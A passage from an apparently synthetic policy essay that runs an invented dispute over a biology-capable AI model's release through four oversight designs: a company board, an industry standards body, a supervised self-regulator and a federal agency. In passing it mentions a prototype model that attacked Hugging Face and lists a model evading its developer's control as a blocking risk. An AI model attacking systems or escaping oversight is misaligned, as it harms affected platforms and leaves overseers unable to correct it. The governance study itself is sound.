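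Each departure also makes the next more likely. If two of four leading developers accept a three-month delay and the other two do not, customers can move to the two that kept selling. The remaining members then lose business for a delay that does less to protect the public. A body could exempt members when an outsider releases a comparable model, as OpenAI's framework partly does, but then one reckless company could lower the standard for everyone.

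Members have some power over outsiders. Nvidia signed the accord and sells the chips that many developers need, and Google rents out computing power. They could refuse to supply a developer that had defied a panel. But a group of companies that cut off a competitor would face a much greater antitrust risk than one that only judged its own members. A developer with its own chips or a foreign supplier could also carry on without them. A government that wanted such a boycott would do better to order it by law.

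Rulings are harder to enforce against open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall weights that people have already copied, and users can remove many of the safeguards. Websites that host models could agree to take down any that a panel had ruled against. This would make those models harder to find, but existing copies would remain.

Some companies outside the accord may limit themselves voluntarily. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) links to a report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has set limits on its open models. DeepSeek did not sign the accord, so an American panel could not hold it to those limits, but an agreement between governments could if China were willing to enforce it.

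## One disputed ruling taken through four kinds of body

Four kinds of body could rule on a disputed model: a company's own safety board, an industry body without government oversight, a self-regulatory organization (SRO) overseen by a public agency, and an agency that tests models itself or through private evaluators. They are easiest to compare when each rules on the same case.

The invented trial described earlier left a 36% chance that a model at least doubles novices' success at a laboratory task, which would cross its developer's threshold. Suppose the developer rules "not crossed" because the measured ratio was only 1.7, and plans to release the model in 30 days without extra safeguards. A biologist at the outside firm that ran the trial thinks the result is far too uncertain to clear the model. If a miss is close to 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the biologist is right. A larger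 trial would help, but nobody could finish one before the release. Each body would therefore have to rule on weak evidence or delay the release.

### A company safety board

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has unusually strong powers, so it is a best case for this design. OpenAI's policy has a process for employees' concerns but none for outsiders', so the biologist could not bring the case and someone inside the company would have to pass the objection on. The committee's members, all directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, would then see mainly what management gave them.

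A 36% chance that the model crosses the threshold is far too high to rule out a crossing, so under OpenAI's usual default the model would count as over the threshold. The committee could then require safeguards or halt the release within days, and management could not ignore the committee without breaking the company's agreement with California's attorney general. No rival sits on the committee, so it could read the full trial records without putting trade secrets at risk.

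But the company chose that default and can drop it. The committee might also decide that 36% is acceptable, and the biologist would then have no appeal and might never see the reasons. Boards elsewhere may do less. The board committees promised under the White House accord would review compliance, according to Stan, but the accord does not give them the power to stop a release.

### The planned Standards Authority

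Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally hoped for an industry body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, as Stan recounts. The companies then went ahead alone, tentatively calling the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Their idea came from a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body modelled on FINRA, according to the news agency AFP. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the three were already discussing a standards body when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

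The Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Its reported duties do not include ruling on particular models. The biologist might still complain that the trial fell short of the testing standard, or that a certified auditor should not have accepted it. If the Authority agreed, it could presumably withdraw the auditor's certificate, but that would not decide whether the model could go on sale.

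A well-written standard could do more, for example by forbidding a company to clear a model on the basis of a trial whose 95% interval reaches the threshold. The interval here runs from 0.75 to 3.9 and the threshold is 2, so anyone with the numbers could see that the developer's ruling broke the standard. The three companies might not agree to such a strict rule, because even a model that made no difference to novices would need a trial about twice this size to have a 50% chance of being cleared.

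The main argument for the Authority is that it could start soon. Efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump also opposes federal legislation, according to Duball. Three companies can sign a contract without waiting for Congress or the president. Their engineers know better than almost anyone how to get dangerous help out of a model, and they could replace a saturated test within weeks. Even a shared protocol would be an improvement, because people could compare the companies' trials.

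Critics doubt that companies would write demanding standards for themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, joined other organisations in telling Senate leaders that the government should set binding standards and require independent audits (ARI, 2026). Trump was more hopeful about the companies that signed the accord, telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The Authority's reported functions are much more limited than policing. Accounts of the plan do not cover who would hear the biologist's complaint, which files they could open or what would happen to a developer that ignored them.

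### A self-regulator with a supervisor

In June 2026 Google proposed a "FARO", a supervised SRO modeled on FINRA, and Hassabis published his own version in July. Thomas followed with a much more detailed design. He also cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body that would report to the SEC.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that developers at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own hidden tests. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks became serious enough.

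Hassabis's essay contains no procedure for a disputed result. In the voluntary stage, the developer could release the model on day 30 even if the body shared the biologist's doubts. In the compulsory stage, the model would need a pass, but Hassabis does not explain whether a model with a 36% chance of crossing the threshold would get one. Thirty days is also too short for a new trial with people, so the body would have to rely on automated tests or the developer's own trial.

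Thomas trusts the companies less than Hassabis does. Hassabis would let the standards body choose the benchmarks that decide which developers it covers, but Thomas gives that choice to the supervisor because established companies could otherwise influence the benchmarks to suit themselves. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry. Thomas would put a levy on companies that supply computing power, with upper and lower limits set in the statute, so that no single developer has much influence over the budget. Google would still have some, since it supplies computing power as well as developing models.

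Hassabis and Thomas also want different people in charge. Hassabis's board would include leading technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Thomas thinks governors need judgment and the ability to stand up to companies more than scientific eminence, and he wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. That should keep out cranks and industry loyalists, but it also lets the developers block someone they expect to be strict.

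Hassabis, Google and Thomas all want the rules to cover foreign models. Thomas says Google eventually wants each country to test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. Thomas would not let foreign companies vote on American rules. He would also require models to pass before a developer uses them internally, whereas Hassabis's review comes before release. Thomas's requirement would have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

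In the biologist's case, enforcement staff under Thomas's proposal could audit everything from the choice of training data onwards, so they would probably see what the biologist saw. The developer would have to hold the model back until it passed. But Thomas does not set a pass mark, so the SRO's rules would have to determine whether an unclear result counts as a failure. If the staff found a violation and the developer contested it, they would first try to agree on a remedy. Formal adjudication would be rare, and appeals would go to the SRO's board, then the supervisor, then a federal court.

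The obvious settlement is to release the model but limit detailed biology help to approved laboratories. Under the earlier assumptions (a loss of 1 for a false alarm, a loss of 50 for a miss, and a restriction that prevents 90% of the harm), its expected loss is about 1.9, compared with 18 for an unrestricted release and 0.64 for the full safeguards. The settlement would avoid most of the harm, but its expected loss would still be three times that of ruling "crossed". It might also leave outsiders without a ruling, because the two sides can agree on a restriction without agreeing on whether the model crossed the threshold.

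Thomas proposes deadlines for writing rules but none for contested findings. FINRA's case against John Saad took about three years to get through the SEC the first time. An AI developer could not wait that long to sell a model, so it would be under pressure to settle even if the model was harmless. The biologist would have little influence, because Thomas's procedure starts when a developer contests a finding. If the staff cleared the model, the biologist could only try to persuade one of the company's safety officers to go to the SRO's board.

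If the developer released the model anyway, it would be breaking rules that have the force of law. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would usually handle major violations with suspensions or large fines.

This design's greatest strength is that it combines legal force with industry pay. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that price, the roughly 43 people needed to assess three kinds of threshold would cost about $43 million a year. The industry could easily afford that, but it is more than four times the annual budget of the government's main AI testing centre. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency the same freedom over pay and procedure, but replies that it has never done so, whereas it has repeatedly set up SROs.

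A full version needs a statute. Until then, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. Once the government's own testers had approved the agreed standards, the government could refuse to buy from developers that broke them. The Standards Authority could fit into this arrangement, which would give it a supervisor of sorts.

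### A public agency

Three bills would give the job to a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Those evaluators might have run the biologist's trial themselves, or at least heard the objection straight away. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

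The other two bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, rely on private verification organisations for testing. MONITOR requires approval before a model is released, so an unclear result would delay its release until the regulator decided. Under FRONTIER, a verifier could report a 36% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, but there would be no binding federal safety standard to settle whether that was too high.

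Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports FRONTIER, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers could. Competition helps only if verifiers win work by being accurate. The pollution auditors in Gujarat competed for clients and cleared most of the plants that were over the limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues instead that, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

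Anthropic has proposed a narrower role for the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the draft bill. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found certain imminent risks would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report them. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

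The biologist would probably lose under this bill. The 36% is the chance that the model has a capability, and somebody would still have to misuse it. If a model over the threshold had a one-in-ten chance of being misused to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, the overall chance would be 3.6%. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block the release, and expects much to depend on the meaning of "imminent" and the burden of proof. A judge might not call 3.6% imminent, although a panel concerned with expected harm could easily find it too high.

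Requiring a judge protects developers from a block ordered for political reasons. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model.

The best reason to use a public agency is that it doesn't need the companies' consent. "No industry gets to police itself," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI bill, in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The Commerce Department has already acted forcefully. Thomas recounts that it imposed export controls after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model and forced the company to disable the model.

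The same episode shows the political risk. The government lifted the restriction after informal negotiations, so outsiders had no ruling to assess. Lau and colleagues report that Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" in September and signed the accord later that month. A Commerce Secretary whom the president can fire might judge a 36% chance alarming or trivial as the president's position changes. Public agencies can be secretive too. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies face a lawsuit over how little they have disclosed about their testing of frontier models.

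Pay is also a problem. The testing centre's $10 million a year would pay for ten engineers at Thomas's figure, with nothing left for computing. As the Institute for Security and Technology points out, a requirement for government checks is effective only if the agency can keep up with new models.

Congress can write AI bills quickly, but passing and applying them takes longer. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks. SAFE AI's sponsors released their draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but for those 18 months would probably have no evaluators inside the companies and no federal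 standards for judging a 36% chance.

SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This liability fits the attack on Hugging Face better than the biologist's case, where the danger is that a person misuses a model that does as it is told.

### The four compared

In the table, "open" means that Thomas's design leaves the point unsettled, and "not reported" means that the accounts cited above of the Standards Authority or the SAFE AI Act do not cover it.

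| | Company board (OpenAI's) | Standards Authority | Supervised SRO (Thomas) | Public agency (SAFE AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can raise the dispute | Management or staff | Not reported | SRO staff, or a developer contesting their finding | Government evaluators; others not reported |
| Who decides | Directors of the nonprofit | Not reported | SRO staff; adjudicators (open), then the board | Commerce Secretary |
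| What they see | Mainly what management provides | Not reported | Audits from training data to use after release | Tests run inside the company |
| Default if the result is unclear | Treat the model as over the threshold | Not reported | No release without a pass, but pass mark open | Not reported |
| Time to a ruling | Days or weeks | Not reported | Open | Not reported |
| Who can appeal | No outsider | Not reported | The developer; critics open | Not reported, though sponsors promise due process |
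| If the company refuses | It breaks an agreement with California | Not reported | Extra testing, suspension or fines | Blocked release and civil penalties |

None of these descriptions includes a right for the biologist to appeal a clearance. Such a right would be easiest to add in the Standards Authority, whose founders could write it into their contract before the launch. Adding it to the other designs would require a change to a company's policy or a new clause in a statute.

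The designs would also be ready at different times. If the developer planned its release for spring 2027, OpenAI's committee would exist and the Standards Authority might, but Thomas's SRO and the evaluators in SAFE AI would not. States might step in before then. Lau and colleagues mention that Florida has tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. In the meantime, the biologist's most useful protection might be a clause in the testing firm's contract letting the firm publish the trial's results without the developer's permission.
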